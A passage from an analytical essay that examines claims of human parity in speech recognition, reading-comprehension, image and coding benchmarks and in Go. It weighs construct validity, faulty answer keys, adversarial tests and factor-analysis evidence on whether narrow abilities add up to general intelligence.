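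The calculation below is an independent approximation from those summary figures, not one that Stolcke and Droppo made. The difference between machine and human varies from speaker to speaker with a standard deviation of

√(2.8² + 3.4² − 2 × 0.65 × 2.8 × 3.4) ≈ 2.65 points.

Dividing by √40 gives a standard error of about 0.42. The average difference is −0.1 points, in the machine's favour, and its 90% interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.6. The data therefore support equivalence within one point, but not within half a point. If the two sets of scores had been uncorrelated, the interval would have run from about −1.3 to +1.1, and the data would not have supported equivalence even within one point.

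A one-point margin is wider than the 0.8-point gap between the two human baselines on Switchboard, so a machine could pass and still be clearly worse than IBM's best transcriber. Microsoft's 2016 system was 0.7 points behind that transcriber. If the scores varied about as much between speakers, the interval would run from roughly 0 to 1.4, and the system would fail the test.

On CallHome, the same method gives an interval of about −2.0 to +0.2. The machine was at worst slightly behind Microsoft's vendor, but it fails the equivalence test because it may have been two points ahead. The figures leave out two people who came on the line only occasionally. The system assumed one speaker on each side of a call, and it got 37.5% and 64.7% of these two people's words wrong.

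### Familiar voices and different mistakes

Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. A system trained on someone's voice could have an advantage that it wouldn't have with new speakers.

Stolcke and Droppo replied by analyzing the four new speakers separately. The machine's error rate was 7.5% on them and 5.9% on the familiar speakers. The human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same difference, with 7.7% and 6.0%. The new speakers were apparently just harder to understand. This is a good answer, but four speakers are too few to settle the matter. With differences as variable as those in the calculation above, familiarity could have lowered the machine's error rate by a percentage point or two without being detectable in this comparison.

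They also ran a guessing game at a speech-technology conference. Visitors saw the reference transcript of an utterance beside a human transcript and a machine transcript, at least one of which contained an error, and had to pick the human one. Players were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than chance. Most had some background in speech processing. They judged the text alone because the equipment for playing the audio didn't work.

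The machine made one kind of mistake far more often than human transcribers did. On Switchboard, it made 29 errors in which it wrote "uh-huh" for "uh", compared with 4 for people. The two sound similar but have opposite meanings, since people say "uh" to ask the other person to wait and "uh-huh" to ask them to carry on. A voice assistant that confused the two would interrupt people who were pausing and stay silent when it was expected to speak.

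Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, re-examined the same human and machine transcripts in more detail. They couldn't reproduce Microsoft's scores because its researchers had not fully described how they tidied up the text before scoring. With their own rules, they got error rates on Switchboard of 7.0% for people and 6.9% for the machine, both about a point higher than Microsoft's. The choice of rules for things like contractions therefore changed both scores by more than the disputed difference between them, though in the same direction.

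The error totals were nearly equal, but people tended to leave words out, while the machine tended to write down wrong ones. On CallHome, the machine omitted about half as many words as the human transcribers. People missed more than 13% of conversational words such as "um", "well" and "yeah". The machine was 80% more likely than people to replace a content word with something else, such as "jazzercise" with "jazz exercise".

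WER counts a missing "um" as heavily as a wrong noun, even though only the wrong noun could mislead someone reading the transcript. Equal scores therefore probably made the machine's transcripts look a little more useful than they were. Mansfield and colleagues instead argued that a machine might need to transcribe better than people before it could converse as well as they do, because listeners use "um" and "yeah" to keep a conversation going even when they don't write them down.

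### A corrected answer key

Until 2022 everyone in the dispute had scored transcripts against essentially the same reference. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to listen to the calls again and correct the reference. The largest problem was a conversion script that expanded every contraction, so a spoken "I'm" appeared in the reference as "I am". The researchers also changed the scoring so that systems no longer lost points for leaving out "uh-huh" and similar sounds.

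The full set of changes lowered the word error rate of an IBM research system from 4.63% to 2.30%, including a drop from 4.39% to 2.72% due to corrections to the reference transcript. About half of the errors originally counted against the system had therefore come from the reference and the scoring rules. Mistakes in a reference penalise every transcriber, but they matter most for the best ones because they make up a larger share of a small error count.

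Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts from commercial services that employ people. The two better ones had error rates of 4.33% and 4.84%, at $2.75 and $1.25 a minute. These transcribers could hear both sides of each call, so lack of context can't explain why they lost. Two other products, one of them a "first draft" service, had error rates of about 12% and 13%, almost entirely because the transcribers had skipped words. When people wrote a word down, they were right about 97% of the time, even at the cheapest service. None of the commercial speech recognisers matched that figure on complete calls, but IBM's research system beat it with 98%.

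There are reasons to discount some of the IBM system's lead. Its developers had acknowledged that they tuned it on the test set and that it had trained on most of the speakers. The system also received the calls already divided into utterances, which made the job easier. Faria and colleagues, who worked at the speech-technology company Mod9, tested five other recognisers with and without this help, and the one that benefited most improved by 1.3 points. If IBM's system had lost that much, it would have scored about 3.6%, still better than either human service. Ordinary commercial recognisers were closer to people, and the best of them scored 4.50% without the help, between the two human services.

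The checks on Microsoft's claim reached opposite results. In early 2017, a better human baseline showed that machines had not yet reached parity, but a better reference transcript later showed them clearly ahead of paid professionals. For Switchboard, premise 1 of the argument from parity to AGI now looks sound, at least when machines are compared with the transcription that customers can buy. Faria and colleagues did not rescore CallHome or IBM's 2017 transcribers, so their result does not show that machines beat the most careful people, or that they beat people on the harder calls.

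### Noise, with people listening too

Switchboard's callers are native speakers of American English on fairly clean lines. In its 2017 announcement, Microsoft listed noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents and languages with little training data as unsolved problems. Many researchers have since tested machines in such conditions and found high error rates. But a high error rate refutes parity only if people do better on the same audio, because people also struggle to understand speech in noisy places.

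Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, made that comparison. Native speakers of British English and several recognisers heard the same sentences through steady noise or recorded pub noise, and some of the speakers wore cotton face masks. The sentences came without context, which made it hard to guess one word from the others. According to the University of Zurich, in *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, people outperformed most of the systems, but the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper beat them in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. Whisper had trained on more than 500 years of speech, while people learn the same skill in a few years of childhood.

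The machines had a larger lead in *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), which used 30 English recordings, with and without added noise. Twenty listeners could pause and replay them. On the clean versions, people got 95.1% of the words right (a WER of 4.9%), and the best recogniser got 98.1%. With noise, people fell to 85.6%, while the two strongest systems stayed at 94 to 95%. Two older recognisers dropped to 58% and 70%, so a claim about speech recognition in noise depends heavily on which model the researcher picked. De Oliveira and colleagues say only that their listeners had diverse backgrounds. Some may have had English as a second language, which would put the human score below what native speakers could achieve.

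Results are less favourable in Arabic, which has less training data. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) tested three groups of people, Whisper and another recogniser on Arabic sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. The table shows the error rates at the lowest and highest noise levels.

| Listener | WER, mildest noise | WER, loudest noise |
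|---|---|---|
| Blind people (10) | 2% | 15% |
| Sighted people with normal hearing (20) | 5% | 40% |
| Whisper | 6% | 45% |
| TurboScribe | 8% | 50% |
| People with hearing loss, without their aids (10) | 20% | 75% |

Aldholmi found no significant difference between the machines and the sighted group. With so few listeners, that's weak evidence of parity, especially as both machines did worse than the sighted group at every noise level. The figures also need some caution, because for sighted listeners in the loudest noise the paper gives 32% for commands and 18% for questions, which can't combine to give the overall rate of 40%. In both sets of figures, Whisper did better than people with hearing loss and much worse than blind people, who often become unusually good at picking speech out of noise.

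People may keep a bigger advantage when voices overlap. In *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), listeners who heard two people at once repeated the sentence they had been told to follow with 92% success, while a recogniser produced fragments of both speakers or gibberish. This is thin evidence, since the study had nine volunteers, took some of its human figures from earlier studies and tested one recogniser. The recogniser also improved a good deal when other software separated the voices first, which suggests that part of the problem lay in the set-up.

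Results for emergency radio are mixed. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compared how well people and machines transcribed New Jersey licence plates from damaged radio audio, where a listener can't use the rest of the sentence to guess a missing letter. People did significantly better than Google's recogniser, but a system built on Whisper did better than people with one type of radio encoding when the gaps in the signal were short.

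Machines can also do worse than people on much easier material. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a WER of 5.14% for its automatic transcripts of American religious radio, measured against human transcripts. Two people who transcribed the same clips differed from each other by 2.57%. The machine's rate is twice as high, though the paper calls the gap modest. The human figure comes from 100 clips and the machine's from 599, so some of the difference may come from the choice of clips.

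When speech is disordered, a listener's familiarity with the speaker seems to matter more than whether the listener is human. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) concerns one Czech speaker whose illness makes speech very hard to understand. Strangers could make out essentially nothing from short recordings. Four of the speaker's assistants did better, and the best of them, who already had a good idea of what the recordings would say, significantly outperformed a recogniser adapted to the speaker's voice. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation* (2026) reports a pilot with three patients and listeners who were not native speakers of English. Whisper did better than most of the listeners with one patient and worse than all of them on another patient's sentences.

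### Accents, and the missing listeners

Most research on accents does not include human listeners. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues found that leading commercial recognisers made far more errors with Black Americans than with white Americans. Mansfield and colleagues put the difference at more than 80% on average. This was strong evidence that the products served some customers badly, but it only compared two groups of speakers. Testing parity would also require human transcribers' error rates for each group.

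Speech recognition systems have changed since 2020, but studies of accented speech still give very different results. McGuire tested Whisper on English sentences read aloud by people whose first languages were Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish or Vietnamese. Its match error rate was 5.4%, which he describes as approaching human accuracy, but his human figures came from other recordings, mostly of native speakers. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a WER of about 38% for a large Whisper model that scores 2 to 3% on a standard set of audiobooks. According to the paper, the two sets of recordings differ in more than accent, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of accent alone. Neither study had people transcribe the same recordings, so the results don't show whether Whisper did better or worse than a person would have.

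Operating conditions can affect accuracy more than accent does. Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, recorded customers' questions for NatWest, a British bank, in Scottish, southern English and other accents. For ten of the eleven systems they tried, error rates for the best and worst accent groups differed by no more than about three percentage points, and Whisper did slightly better with Scottish speakers than with southern English ones. The exception, which processed speech one second at a time, got 22% of words wrong for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. The same model got only 11% wrong for Scottish speakers when it could process a whole recording. Competing voices had a much larger effect, raising average WER from 6% on clean audio to 20%. Average WER rose to nearly 29% when the researchers simulated poor devices and quiet speech.

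Fast speech is another weak point. For *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded three researchers with different accents discussing scientific papers. CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed for word-for-word transcripts, had a 5% error rate on the Australian's speech and 26% when the same speech was played 1.5 times as fast. The 5% figure is probably too low, because the reference transcript was CrisperWhisper's own output, corrected by a person. It is again unknown whether people would have done better on the fast version.

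Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) report in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* that accents, emotional speech, noise and conversation cause failures that tests on clean speech don't reveal. They work for Hume AI, which sells voice software and has an interest in customers judging products by how well they handle these conditions. Their tests of speech recognition had no human listeners either.

### Invented text

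People usually leave a gap when they can't make out a word, but recognisers such as Whisper, which also learn to predict likely text, often fill it in. In Patman and Chodroff's experiment, according to UZH, listeners tended to write sentence fragments, while Whisper tended to write complete, grammatical sentences that filled the gaps with completely wrong information.

Automatic transcripts can change a speaker's words in ways that are easy to miss. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) reports a manual check of 200 utterances from recordings of everyday family life. In 84 of them, the automatic transcript had changed the words in a way that made the speech more grammatical or complete. One speaker broke off after "I mean a", but the transcript read "I mean us". In a study of how parents talk to children, such transcripts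 would make the parents' speech look tidier than it was.

At other times Whisper gets stuck and repeats itself. De Oliveira and colleagues found recordings for which it wrote more than 21 wrong words for every word spoken. They scored any such transcript as 0% accurate, the same as a blank one, so that a few extreme errors wouldn't dominate the average. This is sensible for comparing typical performance, but it means Whisper's lead over their listeners doesn't fully reflect a kind of failure that people don't have.

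WER penalises a missing word, counted as a deletion, and a plausible but wrong word, counted as a substitution, by the same amount. A reader can see a gap and go back to the recording, but has no sign that a word in a fluent sentence is wrong. In the NatWest tests, recognisers sometimes transcribed "60" as "sixteen" or "six". A customer who asked about the last 60 days of spending could then get a correct total for the wrong period, with nothing in the answer to suggest a mistake.

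## Whether a benchmark score shows the ability it is named after

The checks on translation and speech mostly concerned premise 1, that a system does as well as people on a test. Premise 2, that the test measures the ability it is named after, can be false even when the score is accurate and the comparison with people is fair, just as a pupil can pass a French exam by memorising model answers.

Psychologists say a test has construct validity to the degree that its scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure. A construct is something nobody can measure directly, such as openness to experience or mathematical ability, so researchers estimate it from things they can observe, such as answers to questions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care less about how a system does on a particular maths benchmark than about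 whether it can do maths, because they may want it to price insurance or file a tax return.

An accurate score can mislead about a system's ability. The system may use a shortcut, a feature of the items that tends to accompany the right answer. The items may be faulty, or the system may have seen them in training. The system may also have the ability only under the conditions of the test.

### Finding the answer without reading

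SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a phrase in the paragraph, which the system has to pick out. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2 on a measure of how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that systems were looking for words from the question instead of working out what the paragraph meant. To test this, they added to the end of each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The added sentence was about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who "had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV". Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system correctly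 picked Elway from the original paragraph but picked Dean after the sentence was added.

A program drafted these sentences by swapping names, numbers and adjectives in the question for similar or opposite ones, making up an answer of the right type and turning the result into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that conflicted with the correct answer. In the harsher version, the researchers tried up to five such sentences and kept the one that produced the worst answer. In the milder version, they added one at random.

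| | Original paragraphs | One random sentence added | Worst of up to five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Average of 16 systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

The milder version is the better comparison, because the harsher one exaggerates the effect on people. Anyone who answers a question five times may slip up once. On the milder version, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost about 29. The extra sentence hardly changed the task for someone who understood the paragraph, so the systems must have relied heavily on the paragraph having only one sentence that looked like the question.

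The experiment is persuasive because people took the altered test too. But none of the 16 systems tested had reached the human score, and today's models work very differently. Jia and Liang showed that a system could score 75 or 80 on SQuAD largely by matching words, but that is weak evidence of how a current model gets its answers.

Researchers found other shortcuts in tests of language inference, where a system reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first. Declerck and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which systems saw only the second statement, yet scored higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer. When crowd workers had to write a contradiction, they often just added a word such as "not", so a negative word was a clue to the answer. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, noted that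 because of such biases, researchers disagreed about how much progress the near-human scores represented.

By 2023, the best system outscored people on SQuAD by 8.3 points on the original version and 4.1 on its successor, counting only exact matches. Declerck and colleagues think the original version probably underestimates human performance. Its creators measured that performance by comparing one worker's answers with those of other workers, so someone who marked an extra word could lose the point. They had also advised workers to answer five questions every two minutes.

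At 24 seconds a question, a worker would probably scan the paragraph for words from the question too. People often use shortcuts, and pupils learn some as exam technique. Using a shortcut therefore doesn't prove that a system lacks the ability, since a person who skims may still be able to read. Finding out requires a test in which the shortcut stops working, like the one Jia and Liang ran. People coped with that test, which suggests they could read properly when they needed to.

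### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

On MultiRC, a reading test in SuperGLUE, the best system beat people by 7.8 points. Declerck and colleagues found contradictions in its answer key. For a question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Another question is about an art collector's age when he died, which the passage gives as 81. The key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as true but "81" and "80" as false.

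A careful reader will lose points on such items. A system can get them all right only by luck or by learning the habits of whoever wrote the key. Declerck and colleagues didn't count the faulty items, so nobody can tell from their examples how much of the 7.8-point lead those items explain.

Other SuperGLUE items have answers that people dispute. One task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two phrases. In the answer key, "fall" has the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces". When Declerck and colleagues asked people at a language-technology conference, 17 said the meanings were different and 7 said they were the same. The majority answer differed from the key on three of the six items shown. Six items are too few to estimate an error rate, but unclear items may partly explain why the official human score on this task is only 80%.

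An earlier analysis of GLUE, which Declerck and colleagues also describe, tried to measure the effect. It kept only the items on which five people had all given the same answer, and people's scores rose relative to the systems' by more than three points on average. Some of that shift comes from the method, because choosing items on which people agree is likely to raise their score. But on some tasks the systems scored lower on these clearer items than on the full set. A system that relied on meaning should have found them easier, so this suggests that the systems had learned quirks of the faulty items.

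Leaked items can inflate a score much more. Declerck and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BART, a language model that answered general-knowledge questions from memory. On one benchmark, its accuracy was 76% on material that overlapped with its training data, but below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared there. The comparison is slightly unfair, since people can't recall facts they have never come across either, but the overall score would still have badly misled anyone who took it as a measure of general knowledge.

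Coding benchmarks suffer from both faulty tests and exposure of their problems during training. SWE-bench gives a system a real problem from an open-source software project and runs automatic tests on the code it writes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such problems. OpenAI examined 138 that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

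Flawed tests make a system look worse at programming than it is, while leaked problems make it look better. By the audit's figures, at least 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark, had flawed tests, so a system that wrote correct code for every problem could score as low as 84%. This isn't a strict ceiling, because some correct solutions would still pass the flawed tests. But a system that scores well above 84% may have remembered the expected solutions, which would make its higher score weaker evidence of skill.

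OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. OpenAI also sells some of the models that people judge by these scores, so it has a reason to blame the test when they fail. It has less reason to exaggerate its finding about leaked problems, which casts doubt on its own models' high scores, so that finding is easier to believe.

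Newer benchmarks can have the same problem. In *Separating Signal from Noise in Coding Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI judged about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, or roughly 220, to be broken. A good programmer would presumably fail many of them too, so a fair comparison between programmers and models would have to score both with the same tests or drop the broken tasks for both.

Faulty items can therefore lower either human or machine scores. The mistakes in MultiRC probably hurt careful readers most, while those in SWE-bench Verified caused correct machine solutions to be marked wrong. Similarly, the uncorrected Switchboard transcripts had led to speech recognisers being marked down for errors they had not made.

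### One man's eyesight

The best-known claim that machines beat people at recognising images rests on a human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet. That figure came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. In 2014 he practised on sample images and then labelled 1,500 photographs, making five guesses for each from a list of 1,000 categories. A second person, who had practised less, got 12% wrong. In 2015 developers announced systems with error rates below 5.1%.

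The categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the test partly measures specialist knowledge. Someone who can see that a photograph shows a terrier may not know which terrier it is. A machine that beats people on such items has shown that it can tell the breeds apart, which is useful, but a reader who hears that computers now see better than people will think the claim is about vision in general.

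Shankar and colleagues ran a more careful comparison in 2020 with five trained people. They accepted any correct label when a photograph showed several things, since the original answer key often allowed only one. The newest models matched the best of the five people, but that person still scored higher on everyday objects, with living things excluded.

The study also tested people and models on a second set of photographs, which other researchers had collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. People did as well on the new photographs as on the old ones, but every model did worse, so some of the models' accuracy must have depended on particular features of the original collection. These models are several years old, and the result doesn't show how current ones would do.

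### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Go seems to be a case where premise 2 can't fail, because winning is both the score and the point of the game, so a shortcut that wins is good play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose Go partly for that reason. They describe image classifiers as "not consistently superhuman", whereas KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, was far better than any person.

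They trained a second program only to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but this one played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up which moves KataGo favoured in any position. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The trick worked only when KataGo played with little or no search, and a sceptic could dismiss the wins as a technicality. The researchers blocked the trick and started again.

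The next attacker found a real weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo didn't detect the danger in time. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo set to play at a superhuman level. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, it still lost 72% of the time. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

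The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently without computer help.

KataGo will still beat any amateur who plays ordinary moves. But its record doesn't show that it can identify which stones are safe, which amateurs can do in these positions. "Superhuman" described its results against the kinds of opponent it had met, and doesn't describe its results against a person who knows the ring strategy.

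A defender of KataGo could reply that nobody has tested a human champion in the same way. The attacker could play a copy of KataGo as often as it liked, and the copy never learned from defeat. A professional who was also unable to learn between games might have exploitable habits too. This is a fair point about robustness in general, and no experiment has settled it, but it is a weaker defense against the ring attack, which people can easily learn to counter. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that even novices can follow the explanation.

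Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of repairing the weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, adding examples of the ring attack to its training games, and the resulting program beat the original attacker. For the second, the researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind caused the weakness. They then trained a new attacker against each program. The table shows how often each new attacker won when the defending program used 65,536 steps of search per move, a large amount.

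| Defence | What the new attacker did | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack in training | Built a larger, longer ring | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Kept a very small group of stones inside the ring | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Built the ring on a crowded board | 78% |

A person would see these as the same trick. The programs had learned to handle the rings they had seen, but not slightly different ones. One attacker also found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. This attacker won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo at a lower search setting that was still superhuman, though it did less well when KataGo searched more.

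The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, another new attacker won 81% of games when the program searched a moderate amount, but only 4% when it searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues found that they could protect a program from any one known attack fairly easily. They think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect it from the rest, though nobody had achieved this by 2024.

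Go is useful for judging premise 2 because the usual explanations for a misleading score don't apply. The scoring was correct, and KataGo hadn't memorised an answer key. It still lacked some understanding of the game that anyone would have credited to a person with the same record.

### Looking for abilities in thousands of scores

Attacks and audits examine one test at a time, but psychologists also compare scores across many tests. If two tests both measure mathematics, people who do well on one should usually do well on the other, which is called convergent validity. Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity. Without discriminant validity, the tests may only measure general test-taking skill.

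In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns applied the idea to 4,395 language models from a public leaderboard. All had been tested on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, counting objects and spotting sarcasm.

1. Adjust each score for guessing. If a model gets a share b of the questions right and guessing alone would get a share c, the adjusted score is ln[(b − c)/(1 − b)], apart from a rescaling for each task. On questions with two options, 75% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 2.2. The formula stretches out scores near the top, where each extra point is harder to gain.
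2. Assume that a few hidden capabilities lie behind the 19 scores. Kearns compared the data with random numbers to see how many were worth keeping, and settled on five.
3. Let the size of a model influence its capabilities. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, and ignoring this could make size look like a skill.
4. Estimate how strongly each capability affects each task, leaving room for error.

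In symbols, with n for the number of adjustable values (parameters) in a model, the last two steps are

capability k = wₖ × ln n + individual variation,

adjusted score on task i = Σₖ Lᵢₖ × capability k + error.

The weights L show which tasks draw on the same capabilities. If two tasks are supposed to measure the same ability, one capability should have a large weight for both and smaller weights for unrelated tasks.

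The resulting groups don't match the task names very closely. One capability had its strongest effects on counting objects, working out dates, evaluating logical expressions and recommending films, so the film score reflects something it shares with counting, not just taste in films. Another mattered most for sarcasm, funny misspellings of names and judgements about causes. A third, which appeared mainly in the largest models, affected tasks that require keeping track of several steps.

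Kearns compared this model with two older approaches. The first, the standard factor model from psychology, leaves out size. Adding size improved results on two measures that balance accuracy against simplicity, but made them slightly worse on measures of fit alone. The second, observational scaling laws, does not allow for errors specific to a single test. To compare its predictions with the new model's, Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated the capabilities from the other 18 and used them to predict the best fifth of scores on the hidden task. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model and 1.47 for observational scaling laws.

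That improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The new model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, and one task, on the order of events in time, accounts for roughly 70% of the difference between the averages. The results support the claim that the method works about as well as the alternatives and is easier to interpret. The thesis makes a stronger claim, that the method is the first workable way to quantify construct validity for language models.

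One of its explanations also looks doubtful. In the simplest factor model, a single capability accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common, and Kearns argues that this capability was really model size. With the adjusted scores, the three largest capabilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% when size was included, and 41%, 37% and 14% when it was left out. Including size made almost no difference, so the adjustment in step 1 seems to have broken up the dominant capability.

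The method can't detect a flaw that many tests share. If developers train a model on questions from every popular maths benchmark, its scores on all of them will rise together, and the analysis will show an improvement in mathematics. All 19 tasks were multiple-choice, so skill at choosing between options could raise all the scores in the same way. Kearns's data also include no human test-takers. The analysis can suggest which abilities lie behind a model's score, but a claim of parity would also need evidence that a person with the same score was using the same abilities.

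## Whether many narrow abilities amount to general intelligence

The system that Microsoft announced in 2016 could transcribe telephone calls about as well as a commercial vendor's staff, but it could do nothing else, not even summarise a call or tell whether the callers were quarrelling. If developers had built a hundred such programs, each as good as people at a different task, they would have shown that engineers can automate a hundred tasks, but none of the programs could have taken on a new one.

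Premise 3 of the argument from parity to AGI is that such abilities together amount to general intelligence or are a sign that it is coming. The premise is much more plausible when a single model has all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a cybersecurity test. These are the developer's own claims. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, measured 62.7% for the same model with the foundation's standard software, while the higher score came with features that OpenAI had designed. Even the lower score is far beyond a transcription program, which couldn't have attempted any of the three tests.

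Someone who owns a hundred separate programs has to decide which one to use for each job. A general model has to work out from the instructions which abilities a job needs, and it often has to combine them, such as by reading a contract and then doing the arithmetic in it. Its results are also better evidence about untested tasks than the separate programs' results are, because whatever helped it with the first hundred tasks may help with the next.

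How strongly a model's many narrow abilities suggest general intelligence depends on where they came from. A developer can train one model separately for each popular test, and the result would be close to a collection of separate programs. Success at a task the developer had no reason to prepare for is therefore better evidence of generality than another high score on a well-known benchmark.

### The first-step fallacy

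The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy", which he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for the belief that researchers have been moving towards AI along a continuum since their earliest programs, so that every improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards landing on the moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives as examples the chess computer Deep Blue, which admirers hailed as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM's quiz program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3, which others later described in similar terms.

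Written out, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence requires something that the narrow task does not.
2. A system can get better at the task without gaining any of it.
3. Improvement at the task therefore need not bring general intelligence any closer.

Dreyfus and Mitchell argue that narrow systems lack common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing. The expert systems of the 1980s, for example, followed rules written by human specialists. They failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on knowledge they had never thought to write down.

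Mitchell also cites Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He observed that computers could reach adult standards on intelligence tests fairly easily, but that matching a one-year-old at perception and movement was difficult or impossible. If so, the difficulty people have with a task is a poor guide to how much intelligence a machine needs for it, and parity on a task people find hard is less impressive than it seems.

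General-purpose models make the second premise of the objection harder to defend, because the same training has improved them at many tasks together, including some that seemed to require common sense. In 2021 Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and chatbots have since become good at it. GPT-3 was one of her examples of a supposed first step toward general intelligence, and its successors can do far more.

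A supporter of Dreyfus can answer that the monkey has only found a taller tree. But people can rule out climbing trees as a way to the moon because they know how to get there. Nobody knows what AGI requires, so nobody can yet say whether current methods could lead to it. Dreyfus's objection removes one reason for thinking that AGI is near. To show that AGI is far off, a critic would also have to show that today's models lack some necessary ability and that more training of the same kind can't supply it. Mitchell herself described the effect of larger networks and more data as a matter of debate.

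### The general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recounts that Charles Spearman inferred a general factor, *g*, from this pattern in 1904. A similar pattern among AI models would support the version of premise 3 in which parity on one task is a sign of other abilities.

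Researchers look for such a factor with the same mathematics that psychologists use. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, the models take the place of the people and the benchmark tasks take the place of the questions. A simple version works like this:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Convert every score to standard deviations above or below the average of its column.
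3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
4. Look for a single hidden quantity that could produce those correlations.

Each test has a loading, λ, which is its correlation with the hidden quantity. If that quantity is all the tests have in common, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* is

rᵢⱼ = λᵢ × λⱼ.

Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, would produce correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The factor accounts for a share of the total variation equal to the average of the squared loadings, about 65% here.

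Studies of language models have found a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac analysed 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73. A single factor fitted the data poorly. When they added a weaker factor for some of the tests, the general factor still accounted for 65.6% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

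The number of factors depends on the models and tests in the table. A 2023 study by Burnell and others found three, including one for language modelling (predicting text) and one for reasoning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* examined models from 2019 to 2025 and found that all 28 pairs of the eight benchmarks it compared were positively correlated. Its analysis of what remained after allowing for the other benchmarks suggested that models were also becoming more specialised. The paper calls its results preliminary.

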